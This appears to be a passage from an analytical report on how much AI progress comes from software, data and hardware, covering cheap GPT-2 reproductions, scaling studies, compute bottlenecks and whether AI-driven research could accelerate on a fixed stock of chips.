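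A similar comparison by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), includes enough detail to separate these effects. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices in 2019. Karpathy can now beat its average score on 22 tests with a model he trains on eight H100s. The last row of the table shows the hours multiplied by the chips' peak speeds, which come from *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*.

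| | OpenAI in 2019 | Karpathy in 2026 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 168 hours | 3.04 hours | 55-fold |
| Time multiplied by number of devices | 5,376 hours | 24 hours | about 220-fold |
| Cost | about $43,000 | about $73 | about 600-fold |
| Computation at peak speed | 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP | 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP | about 47-fold |

The same achievement can therefore count as a 600-fold reduction in cost or a 47-fold software gain. Cheaper computation accounts for the remaining factor of about 13. The 47-fold figure is approximate, because an H100 reaches its peak speed only in its fastest modes. If Karpathy got half as much computation out of each chip, the software gain would be over 90-fold.

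The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small model to a set loss as quickly as possible, avoids the problem by fixing the hardware at eight H100s. METR (2026), which measures the abilities of AI systems, counts 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. These records cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold improvement. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* attributes nearly all of this to contestants using fewer FLOP. It estimates the total gain for the smallest version of GPT-2 since 2019 at roughly 30-fold, or roughly 300-fold counting better training data and better use of it.

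These results come from very small models. The main contest uses one with 124 million parameters, and METR warns that training at that size probably looks very different from training a model with more than 100 billion. The contest's founder has said that some of the winning tricks are unlikely to work on larger models. Byrnes, whose own case for an overhang relies on a different kind of AI, is also sceptical. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he guesses that better learning algorithms have brought maybe a tenfold gain since 2018, not counting the Transformer, the neural-network design that all these models share.

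Still, Karpathy's figures seem to suggest that the hardware for GPT-4 existed about four years before GPT-4 did. GPT-4 came two generations after GPT-2, so by Epoch AI's rule of thumb it took around 10,000 times as much training compute. If a developer in 2019 had known how to train models 47 times as efficiently, matching GPT-4 would have taken about 210 times GPT-2's original budget, or roughly $9 million, which several companies could have afforded.

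The calculation assumes that a gain on GPT-2 would carry over to a model as capable as GPT-4, which nobody has tested on the hardware of 2019. It also covers only the final training run, and the chips of 2019 may have been enough to train something like GPT-4 but not enough to discover how. Contestants in the speedrun know exactly what result they want, and an attempt at the current record costs them less than a dollar in chip rental, so they can afford to fail repeatedly. A developer in 2019 would have had to find the right methods without knowing that they existed, and each full-scale attempt would have cost millions. Some of today's advantages also come from larger models. For example, researchers used a 70-billion-parameter model to help pick out the most educational web pages for the text collection behind one of the cheap reproductions of GPT-2.

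## How fast software and hardware improve, and how far software depends on hardware

The cheap reproductions of GPT-2 compare modern methods with one small, old model. To judge whether hardware or software has done more for the leading models, researchers need growth rates for the whole field. They have fairly good estimates for hardware, but published estimates for software range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, error bars included, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The estimates differ partly because researchers are measuring different things.

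### More money and better chips

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of four- to sixfold. The largest run it lists, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Other measures of hardware have grown more slowly.

| Quantity | Recent growth per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest language models | about 5 times |
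| Computing power of the largest single data centre | about 3.3 times |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | about 2.5 times |
| Computation that a dollar buys | about 1.3 times |

Epoch AI reports the data-centre figure as a doubling every seven months since August 2024. The chip sales figure comes from Epoch AI's *AI chips* and dates from October 2026. Sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for chips. Growth then slowed, but Epoch AI finds no statistically significant sign that it has slowed further since 2024.

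By the end of 2025, companies had bought AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s. About 16 million H100s' worth was running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, capacity installed more than two years ago makes up about 15 percent of the total.

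Growth in training compute combines cheaper computation with higher spending. The figure for cheaper computation, 30 percent a year, is an Epoch AI estimate that Byrnes cites in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. If it is right, spending on the largest training run has to grow about 3.8-fold a year to account for the rest:

5 = 1.3 × 3.8

That is about 1.9 doublings a year from higher spending and 0.4 from cheaper computation. So most of what people call hardware progress in AI has been increased spending on hardware.

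Performance per chip has risen faster than 30 percent a year. Superintelligence's *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*, a newsletter summary of another Epoch AI study, reports that the leading machines became 2.5 times as powerful each year with 1.6 times as many chips, so performance per chip must have risen about 1.6-fold a year. Performance per dollar rose more slowly, presumably because better chips cost more.

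Counting FLOP also misses part of the improvement, because running a model depends on memory and on how quickly chips can exchange data, as well as on arithmetic. When Epoch AI allowed for this, it found that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in the year when raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The number of AI workers that the world's chips could run may therefore be growing considerably faster than raw computing capacity.

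The largest training runs have been growing about twice as fast as chip sales, so each takes a larger share of the world's chips. The share is still small: if chips reach a third of their peak speed in practice, a 100-day run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP needs about half a percent of the hardware that was running at the end of 2025. If the share doubled every year, it would reach a tenth in a little over four years. A much larger run is already physically possible, but one developer would have to obtain chips that many companies own. Based on Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had less than a quarter of the hardware running at the end of 2025.

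### Estimating software progress

Hernandez and Brown measured software progress in image recognition by retraining old and new designs to the same accuracy and comparing the compute required. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that the result depends on the accuracy chosen. An old design can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so software hardly seems to matter, but it might need an enormous amount to reach a hard target, in which case software seems to explain nearly all the progress.

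Retraining is too expensive for the largest language models, so researchers usually work from records of models that already exist. In their 2024 study, Ho and colleagues started with a formula for a language model's loss:

loss = L₀ + P / N^α + Q / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. L₀ is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, and P, Q, α and β are constants. To include software progress, the researchers replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow with the calendar:

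N_eff = N × e^(g × years) and D_eff = D × e^(h × years)

A model from a later year then behaves like a larger model that has seen more data. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so software multiplies effective compute by e^(g + h) each year. From 2012 to 2023, this annual factor was about 3, which compounds over the whole period to the 22,000-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues later tried to explain.

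With updated data, the 95 percent interval runs from 1.5 to 64. The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time, which is clearly false. If the developers with the best methods also tend to use the most compute, the formula can attribute gains from better methods to compute, or the reverse. Epoch AI cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

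Another problem is that models soon get nearly everything right on a benchmark, a standard test of what they can do, and the test then can't distinguish between them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It gives every model a capability number and every benchmark a difficulty number on the same scale. A model should score about 50 percent on a benchmark when the two numbers are equal.

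They then related capability to training compute, F:

capability = k × ln F + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the software. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average from three families of Llama models, which were used because Meta kept the methods and data the same within each family. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

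The weak point is k, which is estimated from only four models in each family. A lower k means that compute adds less capability, so better software has to explain more of the progress. The Llama 2 models give a k of 0.20 and software progress of about 4-fold a year, while the Llama 3.1 models give 0.12 and about 20-fold. With statistical error included, the range is from 1-fold a year, which means no improvement, to 50-fold.

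A simpler comparison supports the estimate that software improves several-fold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI uses the relationship between compute and scores to calculate that software improved two- to fivefold a year between the two models.

### Reaching an old capability and reaching a new one

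The highest well-known estimate is for catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after somebody first reaches it. The estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI.

Scher used an index that averages ten widely used benchmarks. For each level of the index, he found every model that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, then measured how fast the minimum compute fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline across levels was 16-fold a year. A weighted average that favored the levels he considered more reliable gave a decline of about 60-fold a year. He forecast a 20-fold decline for the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2- to 200-fold.

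Estimates for individual levels ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year, which shows how noisy the method is. When two models appear close together, an ordinary difference between companies can look like very fast progress. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute, a pace at which software would improve more than 200-million-fold in a year.

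A critic objected that the high average came from models such as Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and the largest Llama model. The average fell to 44-fold, the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew this objection. The critic still thought the method overstated progress, because newer models are trained more directly for benchmarks and use more compute each time they run, but forecast a 13-fold fall in the following year for one level of the index.

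Catching up can be faster than moving ahead for several reasons. Followers know the goal is possible, and they may know roughly how the leader reached it. The leader may also have trained its model inefficiently. Most importantly, followers can use distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one that has already been trained. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the capability of a language model called BERT with 3 percent of BERT's training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself.

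Suppose a developer uses 10²⁶ FLOP to reach a new capability, and a rival matches it a year later with 5 × 10²⁴, a twentieth as much. The developer still might not be able to use another 10²⁶ FLOP to get what would have taken 2 × 10²⁷ with the old methods. If the rival saved compute by copying the first model's answers, its method may not work beyond the first model's level.

Catch-up progress therefore indicates how quickly a capability will spread to developers with fewer chips. Whether software can make the leading models jump ahead depends on progress at the frontier. Nobody can observe that progress directly, because measuring it would require knowing how well an old method would have performed with far more compute than anyone ever gave it.

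| What researchers measured | Central estimate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training of language models, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| The most capable models, on combined benchmarks | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| Catching up with existing capabilities, 2023–2025 | 16 or 60 times | 2 to 200 |
| All stages of training (an overall judgement) | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

The last row is the best guess of Anson Ho, who led the first two studies and wrote *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He says his guess might change from day to day. The ranges overlap so much that the studies don't really contradict one another, and they don't show that software progress has sped up since 2012.

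### Gains that grow with scale

Ho is also uneasy about his best guess of tenfold a year. It implies that developers became about a million times more efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model. But the designs of the two models aren't very different.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the study by Gundlach and colleagues, offers a possible explanation. They wanted to find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They first changed one component of a small Transformer at a time, such as the procedure that adjusts its parameters or the way it tracks word order, and measured how much compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most changes altered the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

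The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the gains from each separate change, including the move to the Transformer, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an older design, but the researchers got a 7.9-fold improvement when they made all the changes together.

The older design was the LSTM (long short-term memory) network, which was common in language modelling before the Transformer appeared in 2017. Gundlach and colleagues next trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. They also trained a "retro" Transformer without four of the improvements that researchers made after 2017. For each design, they fitted a curve to the best loss it could reach with a given amount of compute, C:

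loss − 1.9 = constant / C^s

The 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model could avoid. The exponent s measures how steeply the rest of the loss falls as compute grows. It was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the retro Transformer and 0.093 for the modern Transformer.

Ten times as much compute cuts the avoidable loss by about 14 percent for an LSTM and 19 percent for a modern Transformer. An LSTM needs about 24 times as much compute to match the improvement a Transformer gets from 10 times as much. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore makes the Transformer's compute advantage about 2.4 times larger.

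In the experiments, the Transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a better level. Extending the curves to the larger training runs of 2017 gives about a 77-fold advantage. By contrast, improvements to Transformers after 2017 hardly changed the slope, so they help large models by about the same factor as small ones.

The benefit of another advance also grew with scale. In 2020, researchers advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. With 100 times the compute, that meant using about 29 times as many parameters and only 3.5 times as much data. Research in 2022 showed that increasing both about equally was better. This correction saved little compute in small training runs but more in large ones.

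Gundlach and colleagues used these results to estimate the total gain at 2023 levels of compute, and used figures from other studies for what they couldn't test.

| Source of the gain | Improvement in efficiency | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Moving from LSTMs to early Transformers | 352 times | 72 percent |
| Balancing model size and data | 3.7 times | 16 percent |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 times | 12 percent |
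| Total | about 3,360 times | |

The shares are proportions of the logarithm of the total, because the gains multiply. "Everything else" includes a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each piece of text. The total equals about 2.1-fold a year and is still about 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate. For a small training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms might give just a 20-fold gain. Moore's law at its usual rate would give 32-fold over the same period, so small developers may have gained more from better chips than from better algorithms.

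These figures come from a long extrapolation. The experiments took three days on eight older Nvidia chips, and the largest were about 100,000 times smaller than the 2023 training runs the researchers applied the curves to. If the difference between the two slopes were 25 percent larger or smaller, the total could range from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold. The first version of the paper, from November 2025, gave 2.23-fold a year, which compounds to nearly 7,000-fold over 11 years, twice the revised total. Somebody might also find better settings for large LSTMs, since few people have had reason to look for them.

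The size of the total gain is therefore very uncertain. The two advances whose benefits grow with scale account for most of it in each of the researchers' variations, so that pattern is more robust. An earlier, independent study of speech recognition also found that Transformers improved more steeply with compute than LSTMs did, which is further evidence that some designs scale better than others.

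### What the Transformer implies about sudden jumps

Gundlach and colleagues' results support the view that the pace of software progress depends on computing power. If most of that progress came from using a few old ideas on ever larger computers, it should slow down when compute stops growing. In a hypothetical series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, identical except that each uses more compute than the last, efficiency appears to improve by 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, even though it stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers.

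A shortage of compute would also make new ideas of this kind harder to recognise, because their advantage might not show in small experiments. The shortage might take some time to slow progress. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) forecast that growth in compute would slow by around 2029 and offered a guess that AI progress would slow perhaps two or three years later.

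The same experiments also give some support to the view that a late breakthrough could cause a jump. One invention contributed far more than all the small improvements combined, and nobody could have predicted its date from the steady growth of compute.

If LSTM developers had adopted a modern Transformer in 2017, they would have gained about 77-fold in effective compute. At Bengio and colleagues' growth rate of 10- to 30-fold a year, this gain from the biggest known advance in the field would equal 1.3 to 1.9 years of progress. A jump of that size would shock anyone planning around the next model, but it is far smaller than the jumps in the most dramatic late-breakthrough scenarios.

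Discovering the Transformer later would have brought a bigger jump. Suppose researchers had not found it until 2023, and developers had kept buying chips to train LSTMs as large as that year's Transformers. By the study's figures, even an early Transformer would then have given them a 352-fold gain at once, or roughly two years of progress at today's pace. As in Shulman and Sandberg's argument, the jump grows with the amount of hardware that accumulates before the idea arrives.

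So software's dependence on hardware makes progress more gradual once developers have an idea, but more abrupt if they find the idea after the hardware has been built. For example, a design that scaled better than the Transformer could look unimpressive in small experiments, but on the clusters companies already have, it could match a Transformer trained with hundreds of times as much compute. Ho thinks such designs are probably hard to find, since thousands of researchers have been looking, though he can't rule them out.

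### Better algorithms or better data

Gundlach and colleagues measured how well models predict one fixed collection of text, so their experiments couldn't detect the benefits of training on better data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better data has produced most of what is called algorithmic progress. He thinks forecasters should treat data as a third input instead of counting it as part of algorithms.

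Millidge's best example compares Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, with Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025. He considers their designs and training methods practically identical, yet Qwen3 is far better. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on ordinary web pages. Qwen3's training data was larger and included huge amounts of AI-written mathematics, computer code and questions much like those in benchmarks. Companies also pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write examples. Millidge estimates that two suppliers of such data, Scale AI and Surge AI, each have yearly revenue of around $1 billion, though he accepts that developers spend much less on data than on compute.

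Millidge said his argument was based on experience, without detailed evidence, and proposed testing it by training old and new designs on old and new data, with the same amount of compute each time. Patel and Han reported a very similar experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model design and a public collection of text. They trained small models on the combinations of design and text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and gave them ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice.

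Changing only the data from the 2019 version to the 2025 version cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, while changing only the design cut it by a factor of 3.7. Patel and Han concluded that the data had contributed more than three times as much as the design had.

The conclusion is reasonable for models of this size, but the exact split is less clear than it seems. If the gains from data and design were independent, together they should have come to about 44-fold, but the combined gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Data accounts for more than half of this gain whichever is counted first, but the order changes its share. If we credit data with its full 12-fold gain, better designs add only 1.25-fold, and data accounts for about 92 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. If we credit designs with their full 3.7-fold gain, data adds about 4-fold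 and accounts for 52 percent.

The result may also not carry over to the leading models. A small model can't absorb much, so it benefits greatly from training on only the best text. A large model can also learn from mediocre text, and strict filtering could leave it with too little training data. Patel and Han also point out that saving compute wasn't the main purpose of many design changes. Those changes made it possible to train on huge clusters without the process breaking down or running out of memory, a benefit that small experiments can't measure.

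Ho thinks both explanations are partly right. He notes that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and that this is easier to explain by better data than by a few ideas that need ever larger training runs.

If he is right, software depends less on hardware than the Transformer's history suggests. A company can filter text or design better practice tasks for its models without building another data centre. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt told Patel and Han that automated researchers could make this kind of progress quickly by testing one collection of data after another.

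But the gains from better data are also limited. Most of the collections Patel and Han tested were selections from the same archive of web pages, and choosing more carefully from a fixed supply can only help so much. New examples from human experts take time and money. Models can also write new material, but the best of it may come from a large, already trained model, in which case the gain still depends on hardware.

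Millidge argues that if developers need examples from experts for one skill after another, their models probably can't learn as efficiently as people do. He therefore expects human-level AI somewhat later. His argument also implies that part of the measured progress is narrow, because training on questions that resemble a benchmark can raise a model's score more than its general ability.

### What share each input can claim

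One way to divide recent progress between training compute and software is to assume that compute grows fivefold a year and try different rates of software improvement. Each share in the table is again a proportion of the logarithm of the total, rounded to the nearest percent.

| Software progress per year | Better software | Cheaper computation | More spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 41 percent | 10 percent | 50 percent |
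| 6 times | 53 percent | 8 percent | 40 percent |
| 10 times | 59 percent | 7 percent | 34 percent |

Capability scores lead to a similar estimate. In the data that Ho, Denain and colleagues used, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, and software alone would have produced about 0.3 units, or a little over half. That is close to the even split that Davidson and Houlden assumed in their forecast. But the range that Ho, Denain and colleagues give for software is wide, at 0.1 to 0.5 units, or about a fifth to nine-tenths of the total.

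The best available estimate of software's share is "about half", but it isn't a very good one. Estimates of the share from cheaper computation vary less, and are a tenth or less in every row, far below the share from companies' spending on larger training runs.

More data would narrow these ranges, but part of the problem is deciding what to count. Byrnes gives the example of a company that gets 60 percent of the theoretical speed out of its chips. It buys many more, has trouble connecting them and drops to 40 percent. Its engineers then write better code and get back to 60. An engineer might call this a 1.5-fold gain in software. An outsider who compared the company before and after would see more hardware running at the usual efficiency. Adding the engineer's software gain to the outsider's hardware gain would count the same progress twice.

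Distillation causes a similar problem. When a small model learns from a large one, researchers usually record only the compute used to train the small model. The saving then looks like better software, even though much of it came from the compute already used to train the large model.

Dividing the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 among its causes takes a lot of judgement. Byrnes suggests factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for code that uses the chips better and 8 for better data, but he chose these numbers so that they would multiply to 600. Comparing the chips' peak speeds and rental prices gives a hardware factor of about 13, more than twice his figure.

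The largest ambiguity comes from gains that need both software and hardware. Over roughly the period that Gundlach and colleagues studied, the compute in the largest training runs grew about ten-million-fold. If we attribute their whole 3,360-fold gain to software, software accounts for about a third of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. If we attribute to software only the 20-fold gain that a small developer would have seen, and the remaining factor of 168 to hardware, software's share falls to about an eighth. Developers got that factor of 168 only because they had both the Transformer and the chips to make full use of it.

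## Whether software research can speed up on a fixed stock of chips

A software intelligence explosion would have to happen without new chips, which helped developers get so much out of the Transformer. How much faster AI systems could do research than people using the same chips depends on how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments.

### Why research waits for experiments

AI researchers, like human ones, would need compute to test their ideas. Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) describes how this could prevent an explosion. AI systems could design experiments better and waste less compute on them, but only up to a point. After that, each result would take more chip time, and ideas would keep getting harder to find. Progress would then slow, however many AI researchers a developer had.

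Suppose a company's chips can complete 1,000 experiments a month and one in 100 leads to an improvement, so the company makes ten improvements a month. AI researchers with better judgement might choose experiments so well that one in ten succeeds, which would make progress ten times as fast. If every experiment succeeded, progress would be 100 times as fast. To go any faster, the researchers would have to run smaller experiments or find improvements without running experiments.

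### How far labour can replace compute

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to researchers' pay, σ is roughly the percentage by which companies increase the compute they use per researcher. When σ is above 1, compute and researchers are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed amount of one limits what adding more of the other can achieve.

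The usual formula keeps this elasticity constant:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Y is the pace of software progress, K is research compute and L is research labour, all set to 1 at the start. The weight α sets how much compute matters relative to labour. If ρ is negative and K stays at 1, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and Y cannot rise above α^(1/ρ).

Davidson gives compute and labour equal weight, so α is 0.5. With a ρ of −0.2, the ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32, so an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could make software progress at most 32 times as fast. With a ρ of −1, they could at most double its speed. The table also shows the effect of 900 times the labour, the increase that Davidson and Houlden simulated.

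| ρ | σ | Pace with 900 times the labour | Pace with a million times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 17 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 30 | 1,000 | none |

Estimates of ρ from other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15, according to Forethought. Epoch AI researchers used a figure from American manufacturing, equivalent to about −0.4, to argue that a software explosion would end before improving efficiency tenfold.

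Davidson doubts that such figures apply to AI research. Economists measure them where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, but an explosion would multiply labour by thousands. The figures also describe what happens when a factory hires more workers, not when its workers become smarter or think faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Estimates of ρ also tend to be closer to zero over longer periods, perhaps because companies reorganise their work around whichever input is plentiful. AI systems that do research and think very quickly might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

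He also thinks the ceilings are too low to be believable. After asking AI researchers what they could do with unlimited labour, he finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 doubtful, so he puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. His argument rests on informed intuition, and he accepts that a sceptic could insist that the ceiling is low.

The choice of equal weights matters more than Davidson suggests. If a company spends its research money efficiently, α should match compute's initial share of that spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of training models. If compute made up the other two-thirds, the ceiling for a ρ of −0.2 would fall from 32 to about 7.6.

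### What four companies did as computing got cheaper

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ using data from AI companies instead of factories. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

Their method relies on the fact that computation became much cheaper over this period while researchers didn't. They looked at how strongly the companies responded:

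ln(compute per employee) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ is 2.58, which would mean that when the price of compute halves relative to wages, companies use roughly six times as much compute per employee. Compute and labour would then be easy to substitute for each other, and a fixed supply of chips would put no ceiling on progress.

They then tried a version in which the useful input is the number of experiments close in size to the company's largest training run. Suppose a company has 100 times as much research compute as it had a few years ago, but its largest training run has also grown 100-fold. If its experiments have to grow by the same factor, it can run no more of them than before. By this measure, experiments became more expensive even though each calculation became cheaper. The companies did little to replace experiments with people in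 response, and the estimate of σ was −0.10.

A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments. So data from the same four companies appear to show either that chips would hardly be a bottleneck or that they would be an almost total one.

Whitfill and Wu see one reason to prefer the version with large experiments. If raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the result, but doing so reversed it. But the data for that version are worse. The companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments each company could run constant.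 They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed much.

The assumption that experiments use a third as much compute as training is doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that only 10 percent of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, which would mean experiments used nine times as much compute as training. A constant error in this ratio wouldn't affect σ, but nobody outside the companies knows whether the error was constant.

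The result that favours substitution isn't very secure either. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe their results as similar in every check, but this change moves σ from above 1 to below it. With equal weights, a σ of 0.89 would imply a ceiling of roughly 300-fold on the speedup.

### Whether small experiments are enough

If algorithms become ten times as efficient, the same chips can run ten times as many experiments on models of a given ability, as well as ten times as many AI researchers. Both inputs then grow together:

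F(A × K, A × L) = A × F(K, L)

Here F is the formula for the pace of research, and A is software efficiency. The ceiling disappears even if labour and experiments can't replace each other at all, because neither is fixed any more. Davidson considers this one of the most important replies to the bottleneck argument.

The reply fails if experiments have to stay close to the size of the largest training runs. A developer that makes training ten times as efficient will normally train a better model with the same amount of compute. An experiment that has to use 1 percent of that run's compute then needs as much compute as before, so better software doesn't let the developer run more experiments.

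Davidson argues that large experiments can't be essential to software progress. The biggest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer experiments at that scale each year, yet software progress didn't slow down. This is reasonable evidence, though a leading company could have avoided a decline in its own experiments by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Cunningham and colleagues also cite estimates that staff numbers at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, and this growth might have hidden the effect of a growing shortage of experiments.

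He also points out that developers don't need every kind of research to speed up. They could learn to predict the results of large experiments from small ones, stop failing experiments early, improve their data or write better code around a finished model. A single route that needs little compute might take them a long way. This argument is more convincing for a few years' worth of progress than for an unlimited explosion, because any one route may run out of improvements.

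The main evidence on the other side is Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the most valuable advances helped large models far more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate what that could mean with a deliberately extreme formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

If training compute stays at 100, raising software efficiency from 10 to 100 multiplies capability by ten, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 does not increase capability further. Researchers might invent excellent algorithms that nobody has enough chips to use.

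However, they offer another explanation for the historical pattern. Companies expected to have more compute every year, so they looked for methods that would work well at large scale. They had little reason to develop methods that make the most of a fixed supply, although university researchers with few chips do some of this work. If the supply stopped growing, AI researchers could turn to developing such methods, and past progress would be a poor guide to what they found.

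Some evidence also suggests that AI researchers can run out of ideas before they run out of chips. METR tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, where experiments cost very little. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found cheap improvements at first, but their results levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors needed roughly $2,500 worth of work for each 1 percent gain in speed, and their returns fell much more slowly. The agents needed better judgement about what to try, which future models may have, and more compute wouldn't have helped them much.

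### How strong the feedback is now

It is possible to say something about the feedback loop without knowing how well labour replaces compute. Cunningham and colleagues ask how much more research gets done each time AI improves. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI systems are enough to speed up progress with no growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or training compute. Their condition is

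r × e × c > 1

As before, r is the returns to research effort. e is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point of AI capability, and c is the number of points gained when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. On this index, c is about 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They set r at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs both seem to have roughly tripled each year. The condition then requires e to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. For instance, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research more than about 15 percent more productive.

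The actual figure is harder to find. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a 2026 survey, Anthropic staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is a factor of 4^(1/16) per point, or about 9 percent.

At that rate, each doubling of software efficiency multiplies research effort by about 1.5, but the next doubling requires twice as much effort as the last. If all other inputs stayed fixed, each doubling would take about 35 percent longer than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that AI progress is not yet in a self-sustaining acceleration, though they think the feedback is getting stronger.

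The survey is weak evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a similar staff survey provided little evidence about risk. It criticised the sample size, framing and questions, and noted that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high. The survey also measured how much AI helped people with their tasks, but labour is only one input to research. Both problems suggest that the true figure is below 9 percent.

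Other problems suggest the opposite. A 9 percent average over 16 points could hide a much larger recent gain, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The threshold could also be too high. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, as Anson Ho guesses, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate. This probably overstates the drop, though, because researchers who attribute more progress to software usually attribute less to compute, which would lower c and raise the threshold again.

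A second method gives less support for a speed-up. Cunningham and colleagues cite 2023 research that implies one extra point of capability is worth about as much as 16 to 35 percent more AI researchers. To raise total research effort by 15 percent, AI labour would then have to account for at least half of research spending. If the true figure is 16 percent, even a share of 100 percent would barely be enough. No company has published the share of its research spending that goes to AI labour.

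Two of the economists involved, Whitfill and Cunningham, call the calibration "very loose" in a research note for METR, and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

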